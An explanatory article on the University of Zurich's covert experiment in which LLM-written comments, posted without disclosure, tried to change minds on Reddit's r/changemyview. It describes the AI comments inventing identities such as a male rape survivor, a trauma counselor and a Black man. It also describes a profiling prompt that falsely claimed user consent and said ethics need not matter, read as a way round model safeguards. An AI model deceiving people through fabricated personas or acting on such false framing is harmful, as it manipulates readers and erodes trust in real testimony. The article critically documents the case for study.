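# The University of Zurich's covert AI persuasion experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

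## How the experiment worked, November 2024 to March 2025

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted well over a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit, without telling its members that AI had written them. The researchers wanted to measure how often such comments changed people's minds. The forum's moderators made the study public on 26 April 2025. Within a few days the researchers, who have stayed anonymous, decided not to publish it.

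Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and write replies to prompts, generated the comments. The researchers' only account of their method and results is an anonymous extended abstract of a few pages, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), referred to here as "the draft". They shared it with the moderators through a link. The file was no longer public by 30 April, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a saved copy. The draft describes the technical setup in fair detail but contains almost nothing about the content of the comments, for which the moderators, reporters and a later archive are better sources.

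### The forum and its rules

The forum r/changemyview (CMV) dates from 2013 and had 3.8 million users in April 2025, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). A user, called the original poster, opens a discussion by stating a view and inviting others to argue against it, and must answer challengers within three hours. The poster gives a delta (∆) to a comment that changes their view, and can also award one for a partial change. Members treat deltas as an honor, and a running count appears beside each username.

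The researchers illustrate this with a real discussion about teachers' pay. The original poster argued that American schools should pay more to teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. One commenter answered that unequal pay would breed resentment between departments and teach students that some subjects matter less. The poster had not considered this and gave a delta. Another line of argument began as a complaint about free-market thinking, which the poster rejected. The poster gave it a delta only after it became a proposal to raise pay for all teachers.

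A direct reply to the original poster is a root-level comment. Under CMV's rules it must challenge or question at least one aspect of the stated view, so every root-level comment is an attempt to persuade. Replies further down may agree with the poster or argue with each other. The researchers measured success by the persuasive rate, the share of comments that earned a delta. For the human comparison, they counted only root-level comments and credited a comment if a delta appeared anywhere in the replies beneath it.

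r/changemyview (CMV) is an obvious place to study persuasion because its users mark the arguments that moved them, and scholars had used it for years. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of how LLMs persuade, uses a public collection of 20,626 CMV posts and about 1.26 million comments, all from before 2016 and so certainly free of LLM text. The moderators were used to requests from researchers, and one told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help, especially when researchers asked first.

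The subreddit's rules did not allow bots or undisclosed AI-written comments. The moderators restated that rule in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the post that made the experiment public, and added that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. The researchers knew about the rule. In their message to the moderators, they admitted breaking it and apologized, but maintained that the importance of the topic justified doing so.

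### Why the researchers wanted a live forum

By late 2024, several experiments had found LLMs to be at least as persuasive as people. Most shared the weakness that participants knew they were being observed and were often crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Someone paid to read an argument may report a shift in opinion without having changed their mind much. People defending a view they chose to post in public may also be harder to persuade. In their draft, the researchers conclude that nobody could tell how far the earlier findings held in ordinary life. They proposed a field experiment, which takes place in an everyday setting, and describe theirs as the first large one on LLM persuasion.

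That aim conflicted with informed consent, a person's agreement to take part in research after learning what it involves. In replies that Ho quotes, the researchers later told CMV members that a study based on consent could not show how people behave when they do not suspect an attempt to persuade them, as would be the case if a malicious actor used the same tools. The later dispute centered on whether this justified the deception. The university's Ethics Committee had reviewed the project beforehand but could only advise.

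Another attraction of CMV was that its posters ask for counterarguments, so the researchers could describe the setting as ethical on the grounds that nobody received an argument they had not invited. CMV was also a slightly odd choice for a study motivated by propaganda, since the targets of propaganda usually have not asked anyone to change their minds.

### From post to reply

The system handled each new CMV post in six steps, which the researchers showed in a diagram using the teacher-pay post as the example.

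Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first filtered the posts, using web search to check whether a person could answer each one with knowledge from before 2024. The training data of at least one of the models ended in December 2023, so its claims about later events would have been guesses. The teacher-pay post passes easily because an argument about salaries and staff shortages needs no recent news.

The researchers then randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the Generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the Personalization condition, they also received a profile of the original poster so that they could tailor their arguments to that person. The Community Aligned condition used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment began, so that its replies would match the forum's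 style and unwritten norms.

The researchers grouped posts by topic and readability score, then randomly assigned the posts in each group to the three AI conditions, so that each condition received a similar mix of subjects and of easy and difficult prose. This makes comparisons among the three conditions fairly clean, but it doesn't improve the comparison with human commenters, who chose their own discussions.

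The third step applied only to Personalization. If the teacher-pay post had been assigned to Personalization, an LLM would have read the poster's last 100 Reddit posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The profiling model could return "unknown" for any of these. The researchers give no example of a finished profile or of a reply that used one, so it is hard to tell how the profiles shaped the replies in practice.

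In the instructions for this step, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, and added that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users did not know that a study existed. The technology news site 404 Media printed the prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and the political scientist Kevin Munger found it in the researchers' pre-analysis plan, which set out their method. In *do not worry about ethical implications*, Munger interprets the statement as a way around the model's built-in safeguards. He is probably right, since the statement does not otherwise help the model guess someone's age and location, though the passages he quotes contain no explanation for it.

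The prompt that 404 Media and Munger reproduce went to the model that compiled profiles, so it is not evidence of the instructions given to the models that wrote the arguments. Some later descriptions overstate what the prompt shows. For example, *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), an analysis of the comments, says the AI agents had instructions not to prioritize ethics in their persuasive exchanges.

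In the fourth step, the system wrote 16 candidate replies to the post. It used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B for Generic and Personalization, and only the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o for Community Aligned. In the fifth step, an LLM chose one of the 16 through a single-elimination tournament, comparing candidates in pairs and dropping the loser of each pair. The draft does not identify the judging model or the standard it applied. Because each comment posted on CMV had won this tournament, the experiment tested something stronger than a single chatbot answer.

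Finally, one of the researchers' accounts posted the winning reply after a random delay. The delays clustered around 15 minutes and were limited to between 10 minutes and three hours. The researchers do not explain the wait, but a 200-word reply within seconds of a post would presumably have looked automated. In the diagram, the reply to the teacher-pay post opens by arguing that the plan would worsen the teacher shortage. The researchers then checked whether the original poster gave the reply a delta.

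The six steps do not include human review, although the researchers stressed it. They write in the draft that a team member reviewed every generated comment to ensure that nothing harmful or unethical went out. Many readers took this to mean review in advance. Even Willison's (2025) scathing blog post, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, credited the team with checking comments before posting them. But the pre-analysis plan, as Munger quotes it, required only that a researcher review each comment "before or shortly after its publication", so an original poster could read and answer a comment that no human had yet checked. If the reviewer found an ethical problem, or if the comment was recognizably AI-written, the team would delete it and drop that post from the study.

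The researchers later argued that they had not technically broken the rule against bots because a human had reviewed and posted each comment, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media report. That defense is hard to reconcile with their draft, which calls the same accounts "semi-automated" and "AI-powered".

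### The accounts and the number of comments

The researchers tried to launch 34 accounts, but Reddit shadowbanned 21 of them within two weeks. A shadowbanned account can still post, but Reddit hides its comments from everyone else, usually without notice. Automated spam filters imposed the bans, and nothing suggests that they detected AI-written text. The researchers ran the experiment with the remaining 13 accounts. They told CMV members that these averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, which they considered negligible beside the forum's daily total of about 7,000. The average must be for all 13 accounts combined, since over four months it yields 1,200 to 1,800 comments, about the number that sources report.

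In the draft, the researchers say that users never raised a concern that AI had written the comments, and present this as a sign of how easily bots could blend into online communities. They do not mention the 21 shadowbanned accounts. Members who suspected AI also had a reason not to say so in the discussion, because the forum's Rule 3 seems to restrict such remarks. The CMV Mod Team had to assure members that they could discuss the fake accounts under the announcement without breaking that rule. The absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody noticed.

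Published figures for the size of the experiment differ, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,700 | Comments, rounded | The moderators, cited by Ho |
| 1,783 | Comments over about four months | The Decoder |
| 1,532 | Comments in the released archive | Jaidka and Ahmed |
| 1,061 | Posts on which the accounts commented | The draft |
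| 478 | Posts left in the analysis | The draft |

The first two rows are the same number, once rounded and once exact. The exact count appears in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, along with a total of 137 deltas. The archive, which Reddit later authorized the moderators to release, is 251 comments short of the exact count. Jaidka and Ahmed do not explain the gap. Deletion is the most likely cause, since hundreds of the comments disappeared from Reddit overnight after the moderators' announcement, according to the report that Administrata reposted. The archive also covers five subreddits (Reddit forums) rather than CMV alone, and its 33 accounts must include some that Reddit had shadowbanned, so it is not simply a subset of the experiment.

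The draft's figures are smaller because they count posts rather than comments, and because the researchers wrote it while the experiment was still running. They also excluded every post that had since been deleted, which removed more than half and left 478. The 137 deltas amount to a little under 8 percent of all 1,783 comments, but the draft's main claim, that the AI comments persuaded at three to six times the human rate, is based on the 478 posts.

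### The invented identities

Many of the comments were written in the first person as someone who does not exist. The best-known example appeared in February 2025, in a discussion of sexual violence against men. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces it at length. The account claimed to be a man who was raped at 15 by a 22-year-old woman, described how other people had reacted, and used the experience to support a point about how much attention male victims should receive. Another account, genevievestrome, wrote "as a Black man" while criticizing the Black Lives Matter movement. Another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

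The moderators' announcement also lists a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder found an account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, and others that claimed to be doctors, lawyers and veterans. It also lists comments that took extreme positions, such as supporting the death penalty for drunk drivers who kill someone. The experiment's design partly explains these positions, because a root-level comment has to oppose the original poster. The post therefore largely determined which side the AI argued, and the accounts had no consistent politics.

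Jaidka and Ahmed had an LLM label every comment in the archive, and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its identity labels by hand. By this count, 657 comments, or 42.9 percent, contained a first-person claim to a social, professional or experiential identity. The category is broad and counts a claimed job the same as a claimed trauma. A separate label for authority based on personal experience applied to 64.7 percent of comments, while only 3.9 percent cited formal credentials. In one of the more mundane examples, the commenter claims to work in tech and to meet construction workers who explain social issues better than political analysts do. An LLM has no such personal experiences, so if the labels are right, well over half of the comments relied on experiences that never happened.

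The draft does not mention the invented identities. Its description of Personalization covers only the reader's characteristics, which the system inferred from real posts, and not those the AI claimed for itself. The two are easy to confuse, and according to The Decoder, the invented identities were apparently part of the Personalization condition. The archive cannot confirm this because its comments are not labeled by condition or model. The Community Aligned model is at least one other plausible source. It had learned from successful comments by human members, who could draw on their own lives, and a model that imitates such comments can be expected to produce life stories too.

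It is also unclear whether the researchers wanted the identities or merely allowed them. If the review worked as they describe, someone on the team read the story of the 15-year-old and did not class it as harmful or unethical. The comment was still visible when the moderators published their list of accounts in April.

In the draft, the researchers promised to disclose the experiment to the community once it was over. This is called debriefing, which means telling participants after a study what the researchers did and why. On 17 March 2025 they sent the moderators a description of the study, a link to the draft and a list of the accounts. The moderators told CMV's members about the experiment 40 days later.

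## The complaint and the responses of Reddit and the university

The university's Ethics Committee reviewed the project in April 2024, eleven months before the moderators heard of the experiment. The project examined whether AI could reduce polarization in political arguments about values, and one of its four studies would put LLM chatbots into online forums and subreddits. The university does not seem to have published the committee's opinion, but at the end of April 2025 its press office sent several reporters much the same summary.

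### The advice of April 2024

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) gives a full version of that summary. The committee considered the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The press office added that this advice was not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project and publishing the results. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the committee has no power to reject a study that falls short of its standards.

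In the draft, however, the researchers state that the committee approved the study. They used the same word in their message to the moderators, which gave the approval number 24.04.01, and in their replies to CMV members. In those replies, as Ho reports them, they apparently also maintained that the committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a committee cannot refuse permission, its approval may amount to little more than a completed review and a file number. The moderators, who had read the committee's papers, also wrote of what it had "authorized". The committee's advice to inform participants "as much as possible" left some room for researchers who believed that informing them would ruin the study, but its advice about the platform's rules left none. The researchers admitted breaking CMV's ban on undisclosed AI comments,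 and a moderator told Retraction Watch that the experiment also broke Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation. The researchers wrote only that the committee had approved the study, leaving out the advice they had not followed.

The committee may also have reviewed something rather different from the study that took place. The CMV Mod Team wrote that the committee had authorized "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched during the experiment to personalized and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again. But the change more likely came between the review and the launch, since the researchers report in *Can AI Change Your View?* that they assigned posts to all three conditions throughout the four months. The researchers had also told the moderators about a provision that allows group applications before the applicants have fully defined each study. If the Reddit study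 was reviewed under this provision, the committee may have been advising on little more than an outline.

The Atlantic reported that the board had received notice of the study "last month", which would mean the spring of 2025. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the same article describes the board advising the researchers before they began posting, which they did in November 2024. The reporter probably read "April" in the university's statement as April 2025.

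### The message and the complaint

The researchers' message reached the moderators on Monday, 17 March 2025. Logan MacGregor, who had recently become a moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that he found it at about six in the morning. The moderators first questioned whether the message was real. The researchers answered follow-up questions quickly and supplied the committee's papers and the name of the principal investigator, the person formally in charge of the project. MacGregor gives them credit for this and thinks they meant well, though he says most of the other moderators were less forgiving.

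He had come across one of the accounts before, as an ordinary member. He had recognized it as a bot and suspected it was part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, although its comments did not fit that explanation well. He did not report it, which he later regretted.

The moderators work by consensus and took about a week and several drafts to agree on a complaint to the university. They asked the university to advise against publishing the study and to take any steps in its power to prevent publication. They also wanted an internal review of how the study had been approved, and a public apology on the university's website, in a press release and on CMV. They asked for stronger oversight of AI experiments on people and a rule that researchers must get explicit permission from a platform's moderators before any study in which they interact with users. MacGregor considered the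 apology and the promise not to publish the most pressing demands.

Another moderator, known as LucidLeviathan, told The Atlantic that the researchers refused both at first and were surprised by how badly the moderators had taken the news. In their original message, the researchers had apologized only for breaking the rule on AI comments.

The chair of the Ethics Committee replied for the university in a letter that the moderators summarized and quoted in part. The chair said that a careful investigation had taken place, that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, and that the committee would in future apply stricter scrutiny, including coordinating with communities before an experiment began. The committee had no legal authority to prevent publication, but the chair still gave the opinion that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the project yielded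 "important insights" and the risks, such as trauma, were "minimal". The chair also repeated the researchers' view that the bot had done "little harm".

The university's press office confirmed to Retraction Watch on 29 April that the principal investigator had been warned, but neither the press office nor the moderators reported why, which body issued the warning or whether it had any consequences. If the warning was for ignoring the committee's advice, that advice carried more weight than "not legally binding" suggests. The warning could equally have been for the change in the kind of argument, or for breaking Reddit's rules.

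On Saturday, 26 April, the moderators told CMV's members about the experiment and explained that they had waited to give the university time to answer the complaint. They listed the 13 accounts that were still active and locked the comments, but left them visible so members could read them in context. They honored the researchers' request for anonymity, which MacGregor says members challenged more than anything else. He removed a death threat from the discussion. One researcher later wrote to an acquaintance, in a message The Atlantic saw, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

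### Reddit's statement

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, responded under the moderators' announcement on the evening of Monday, 28 April. He called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said it violated academic research and human rights norms, Reddit's user agreement and the rules of the site and the forum. As 404 Media reported, he also said Reddit had not known about the work in advance. The company had banned all the accounts involved and was contacting the university and the research team with "formal legal demands". He did not say what the demands were and did not immediately respond when Ho asked.

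Lee added, as quoted in the Deccan Herald, that Reddit had detected many of the fake accounts and would keep strengthening its detection of inauthentic content. A spokesperson went slightly further in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, saying that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure and had since refined its automated tools. Reddit had indeed shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, but it banned the other 13 only after the researchers handed over the list. It evidently did not realize that the accounts it had caught belonged to a single experiment.

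The company removed the AI comments as well. This cut short the moderators' plan to leave them up for members to read.

### The decision not to publish and the apology

On 29 April the university told reporters that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish their results. The moderators had been asking for this in private for weeks. The researchers agreed three days after the moderators' post and one day after Lee's, so publicity, the legal threat or both probably influenced them more than the moderators' arguments did. None of the parties has explained the change. The university's statement that the decision was voluntary is at least consistent with the committee's role, since the committee had no power to order it and had advised the opposite.

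The researchers then apologized to CMV's members. In the passage that Research Live printed, they offered a "full and deeply felt apology", wrote that they had acted in good faith, and regretted the discomfort the study "may have caused". They also promised to permanently end any use of the dataset.

MacGregor thought the text had been through a communications office and would have preferred a franker conversation, but he accepted the apology as genuine. He thought the researchers had now promised everything the moderators wanted from them, though he still had concerns about the university and the project's funders. He also wondered whether the researchers would delete the data rather than just stop using it, and whether everyone who had interacted with the accounts could be notified. Neither question seems to have received a public answer.

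### Who was responsible?

In its first statements, the university did not deny that the experiment was its own. On 29 April it told 404 Media that, for privacy reasons, it could not disclose the identity of the researchers "or the department where the research took place". It later gave a different account to Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service. According to *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university acknowledged that one of its employees had conceived the study and that the committee had reviewed it in April 2024. But it said that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that none of its researchers or students took part while it ran. The university therefore held the researchers, not itself, responsible for the project and its publication.

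The dates are compatible, since the first comments appeared in November. One can also reasonably argue that giving an employee an ethics opinion does not make a university responsible for what that person does after leaving.

The warning is harder to explain, because a university normally gives formal warnings only to people over whom it has some authority. If the principal investigator was the lead researcher who had left, the university warned someone who had not worked there for about half a year, and the warning can have had little practical effect. If they were different people, someone under the university's authority was still responsible for the project, at least on paper. The university's account could still be correct if that person had no active part in the experiment, but only under a narrow definition of taking part. The university has not publicly clarified this.

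Other details also seem inconsistent with the later account. In the parts of the committee's letter that the moderators published, the chair reported an investigation, defended the value of the results and passed on the researchers' views, but did not disown the study. The researchers introduced the study to the moderators in March 2025 with a University of Zurich approval number, and MacGregor says that the official university documents were one reason the moderators believed them. If the lead researcher had left six months earlier, the moderators were relying partly on the name of a university that would soon say the project was not its responsibility.

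The experiment involved inferring personal characteristics from users' posting histories, and Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner of the canton of Zurich, told Swissinfo that she was concerned about possible violations of data protection law. She had not opened a formal inquiry because her office first had to establish whether the university, one of its faculties or individual researchers had conducted the research. It is unclear whether she ever opened one.

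### Later changes at the university

The university announced on 29 April that its authorities would investigate the case in detail and review their assessment processes. This investigation was presumably meant to be broader than the one that had already led to the warning. The university does not appear to have published any findings.

The cantonal parliament, which oversees the university, debated the university's 2024 annual report on 10 November 2025. According to the record of the debate, Kantonsrat Zürich's *Teilprotokoll* (2025), members spoke at length about costs, sexual harassment and professors' outside income. One member said that science must be especially trustworthy in an age of fake news and that this required ethical conduct from all staff. Nobody mentioned Reddit, but that means little by itself, because the case became public in 2025 and the report covered 2024.

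The promised review rules have not become public either, so they are known only from the wording of the promise. The committee intended to review studies more strictly and to "coordinate with the communities" on platforms before experiments. The moderators had asked for a stronger rule requiring explicit permission.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sided with the moderators on this point in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She explained that researchers who work in a community need the consent of its authorities. The rule originally applied to rural communities, but it also applies to schools, where a researcher asks the administration first. She would have required authorization from CMV's moderators too, as well as a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data. She admitted that she might not have foreseen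 the AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim.

CMV's moderators have said that they would have refused permission, so the study could not have gone ahead there under Hurst's rule. A duty only to coordinate might have let the researchers continue after telling the moderators and hearing their objections.

Even a permission rule would have limited force if the committee could still only advise. In 2024 it had already told the researchers to comply fully with the platform's rules. Following that advice would have ruled out the experiment as designed, but it was not binding. MacGregor took a similar view. He told Community Signal that he could understand eager researchers overlooking the importance of consent, but that somebody in the system should have been able to tell them no. There is no public sign that the university has given the committee that power.

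### Later changes at Reddit

No lawsuit or settlement is known to have resulted from Reddit's legal demands, and the content of those demands remains unknown. Reddit has been much more open about its measures against bots.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the moderators' post, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a tighter verification process. *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the process would use third-party services to distinguish people from bots, and linked the decision to the experiment. 9to5Mac also presented Huffman's plan to "keep Reddit human" as a response to the experiment.

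Huffman followed with a detailed policy on 25 March 2026, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry an "[App]" label. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), these labels were to appear on account profiles from 31 March.

Reddit asks only suspicious-looking accounts to prove that a human runs them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes Huffman as saying that these requests would be rare and would not apply to most users. The first verification methods were passkeys and Apple's Face ID, which work on the user's own device. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. It says it aims to confirm that a person is behind the account without learning who they are. The policy was still selective in November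 2026, when Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* criticized the company for using the appeal of human conversation to sell advertising and AI licenses without routinely verifying that the conversation is human.

These checks might well have missed the 13 accounts. Reddit looks at signals such as how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), but the researchers delayed each reply, and each account averaged only about one comment a day. If Reddit had challenged an account, a member of the team could have passed the check by unlocking a phone. Such verification shows that an account has a person behind it, but not who or what wrote the text. Reddit's site-wide policies do not prohibit AI-written posts and comments, so CMV's ban is still a forum rule that its volunteer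 moderators have to enforce.

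## The dispute over consent, deception and publication

The researchers never denied deceiving CMV's members. They argued that the deception was necessary and did little harm, and at first they wanted to publish the results. Most of the outside scholars whom reporters quoted disagreed, though not all for the same reasons.

### Research without consent

The researchers defended the experiment by arguing that the subject was important, that the study required secrecy, that CMV's users ask for counterarguments, and that the team had reviewed every comment. They also wrote on Reddit that none of the comments advocated harmful positions.

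Research ethics permits some deception. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify it, although she called informed consent a cornerstone of ethical research. Under US federal rules, as Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, a review board can waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm participants' rights and welfare, and the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise. Researchers must also give participants relevant information afterwards where appropriate. These rules did not bind the Zurich team, but they are a reasonable standard for judging its argument.

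The strongest argument for running the study without consent is that people who know they are in an experiment may well behave differently. A consent form has to disclose the experiment, but it can leave out a good deal about it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all participants consented, but the experimenters did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) similarly recruited paid participants and told them only afterwards that AI had altered some of the posts. Neither design reproduces a discussion that someone started for their own reasons, so the Zurich researchers did have a case for secrecy if that was what they needed to study.

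The researchers could have kept the experiment secret without inventing identities. Their instructions to the models that wrote the arguments, which Willison quotes, ruled out "deception and lying about facts and real events", but the next sentence allowed the models to make up a persona and share details of past experiences. Trott calls this a plain contradiction in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*. He also describes it as an instruction to invent a persona, which is slightly too strong, but the wording shows that the researchers permitted the false life stories in advance. They did not mention the identities in the draft, though they could have argued that a real propagandist would invent people too. None of their three conditions isolated the effect of an invented identity, so the experiment could not have shown how much the lies helped.

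Minimal risk is harder to establish. Trott asks how the researchers could consider AI persuasion dangerous enough to study and still assume that their own use of it was harmless. Both could be true, since a propagandist might post far more and for worse ends. But the researchers had no control over who read the comments, and a discussion of sexual violence is likely to attract people who have experienced it.

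Sen and colleagues compare such experiments to medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease. The doctors screen the volunteers, use the lowest dose that works and watch for spread to other people. The Zurich team reviewed its comments but reported no comparable screening or monitoring of their readers in its draft. Samia Hurst, the Geneva bioethicist, told Horizons that participants have to know about risks, even low ones.

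The argument that CMV's users had invited disagreement also has limits, because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments and posting an opinion there does not invite a stranger to infer the poster's ethnicity from old posts. The researchers evidently understood that consent mattered for this profiling, because they told the profiling model that the users had consented. In *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, Coleman reports that Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals asked whether chatbots have better ethics than universities.

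The researchers planned a debriefing, but it came late. According to Trott, deception normally requires a clear procedure for debriefing participants immediately afterward. Some CMV members had answered an AI comment months before the moderators' announcement, and anyone who had left the forum by then may never have heard about it. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that debriefing has practical limits in large or anonymous online studies. It is much easier with recruited participants. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the experimenters warned people beforehand that they might see inaccurate information, and everyone in the conditions where the AI argued for conspiracy theories completed a corrective debriefing before leaving.

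### Swiss law

Swiss law on human research probably did not require consent or even an ethics review. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Research involving Human Beings* covers research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. Under the University of Zurich's review policy, a project's subject matter and aims determine whether it falls within the Act, and a cantonal commission must approve any project that does. A study of how arguments change opinions seems to fall outside the Act. The constitutional requirement of informed consent, reproduced in swissrights.ch's *FCSC Art. 118b*, likewise concerns biological and medical research.

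No law requires ethics review for social science outside the Act, according to the Swiss research-data guidance on forschungsdaten.info, although universities, funders and journals may. The Act's boundary is not entirely clear, since the Federal Office of Public Health's *Research involving humans* names psychology among the regulated fields. Still, the narrower reading of the Act fits what happened, because a faculty committee with only advisory powers handled the project. Data protection law is separate and could still apply to the profiling.

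Despite this gap in the law, the university has a stricter standard of its own. Its *Research involving Human Beings* requires researchers to weigh the burdens and risks to participants against the expected knowledge, and to avoid any that are not absolutely necessary. An invented account of rape seems hard to justify under that rule. But if the lead researcher had already left the university, as it later maintained, it is uncertain whether even this rule still applied to that person.

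### Harm to individuals, groups and the forum

The chair of the Ethics Committee had called the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote in a post quoted by Retraction Watch that manipulating people through deception and without consent is not "low risk". She added that the reactions under the moderators' announcement showed that the study had done harm. Amy Bruckman, a Georgia Tech professor who has long studied online communities, told The Atlantic that she had never seen a worse violation of internet research ethics.

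These strong verdicts rest on fairly thin evidence about individuals, mostly what people said after learning of the experiment. Logan MacGregor, the moderator, told Ho that he felt violated. Willison, who likes to debate online in good faith, found it abhorrent that a fake anecdote could have influenced his opinion. He gave the example of a comment about immigration whose supposed author described a Hispanic wife, her parents from El Salvador and the legal status of several relatives, none of whom existed.

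Learning about the comments may have upset people more than reading them had, but the researchers had always intended to tell the forum, so the distress was a foreseeable result of their study. Blaming the disclosure instead of the study would also imply that the kindest course was never to tell anyone.

The harm to the groups that the AI impersonated is less direct. Trott argues that most people would think it wrong for someone who is not Black to pose as Black online to make an argument that depends on that identity, and he sees no reason to excuse researchers who let an LLM do it. A comment written "as a Black man" also gives readers false evidence about what a Black man thinks. Readers who later learn of the deception may become more suspicious of real testimony, including from abuse survivors, though nobody seems to have measured this effect.

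Several critics worried more about the forum than about any one member. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether CMV could serve its purpose if they did not. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the problem went beyond deception, because the researchers had willfully broken the rules on which a community had built its trust. Giovanni Spitale, a University of Zurich scholar who has studied AI disinformation, opposes experimenting on Reddit users without their knowledge for much the same reason. None of them gives figures on whether people left CMV or posted less. Their argument is about the risk to a forum that depends on good faith, and it would hold even if most members did not mind the experiment.

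Many of the comments were mild, which supporters of the "little harm" view can cite as evidence. The Atlantic's reporter read dozens, thought most were reasonable and nodded along more than once. In the released archive, Jaidka and Ahmed found some concession or partial agreement in 72.6 percent of comments. They also found references to the identity of the reader or of other groups in 46.1 percent. One of their examples was counted because it mentioned teenagers, so the figure does not show that the AI used a reader's inferred profile in nearly half of its comments. But a polite tone does not prove that a comment was harmless, because the story of the 15-year-old was also calm and conciliatory.

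Another defense was that undisclosed bots were already common. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's article wrote that members' trust had been "misplaced to begin with". Another suggested that the researchers might have obtained approval by showing that the forum was already full of manipulation at least as bad as theirs. Nobody has produced a count of such manipulation on CMV. If the forum did have many bots, the experiment would have done less additional damage to general trust, but that would not help a member who took a particular fake story seriously. Trott answers that researchers should hold themselves to a higher standard than what already happens on the internet.

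### The comparison with Facebook

Critics repeatedly compared the case with Facebook's emotional contagion study. For one week in 2012, Facebook altered some users' News Feeds to test whether seeing more positive or more negative content would change what they posted, and it found a slight effect. The study caused an outcry in 2014, and Facebook later admitted that it had handled the research the wrong way.

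Neither Facebook nor the University of Zurich asked for specific consent, but their interventions were quite different. Facebook changed which of their friends' posts users saw, whereas the Zurich team used invented personas to reply to individual members. Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Reddit case "felt a lot more personal" and that Facebook's study paled beside it.

The best-known defense of such experiments also fits Facebook's better than Zurich's. In a post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a legal scholar described what she called the "A/B illusion", in which people object when a company tests two practices on them without consent, but not when it imposes one of them on everybody without testing it. Facebook had to select posts for its feed in some way, so it could at least argue that a test was better than a guess. The Zurich researchers had no such choice to make for CMV,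 whose members would have received about 1,800 fewer AI comments without the experiment.

Appeals to a study's importance may also persuade users less than researchers expect. Straub, in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, reports that nearly 40 percent of users valued transparency most in social-media experiments, a larger share than chose any other factor, including the purpose of the research. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), which advises language-technology researchers on dealing with the press, cites the CMV case as an example of a mismatch between the expectations of researchers and those of the people they study.

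### Whether to publish

The moderators and the Ethics Committee disagreed about publication partly because they were considering different people. The committee's chair weighed the value of the findings against the risks to those who had already taken part. By that measure, it made sense to oppose suppression, since withholding the paper would not change what those people had already read. The moderators were worried about communities that researchers might target next. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* reprints their argument that publication would encourage further intrusions and that researchers "should have a disincentive to violating communities in this way".

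Withholding publication is a real disincentive for academics, whose careers depend on publishing, but it does nothing to deter a propagandist or a company that never meant to publish. In this case, it also came too late to keep the findings from the public, because the draft was already circulating and newspapers had reported its main claim.

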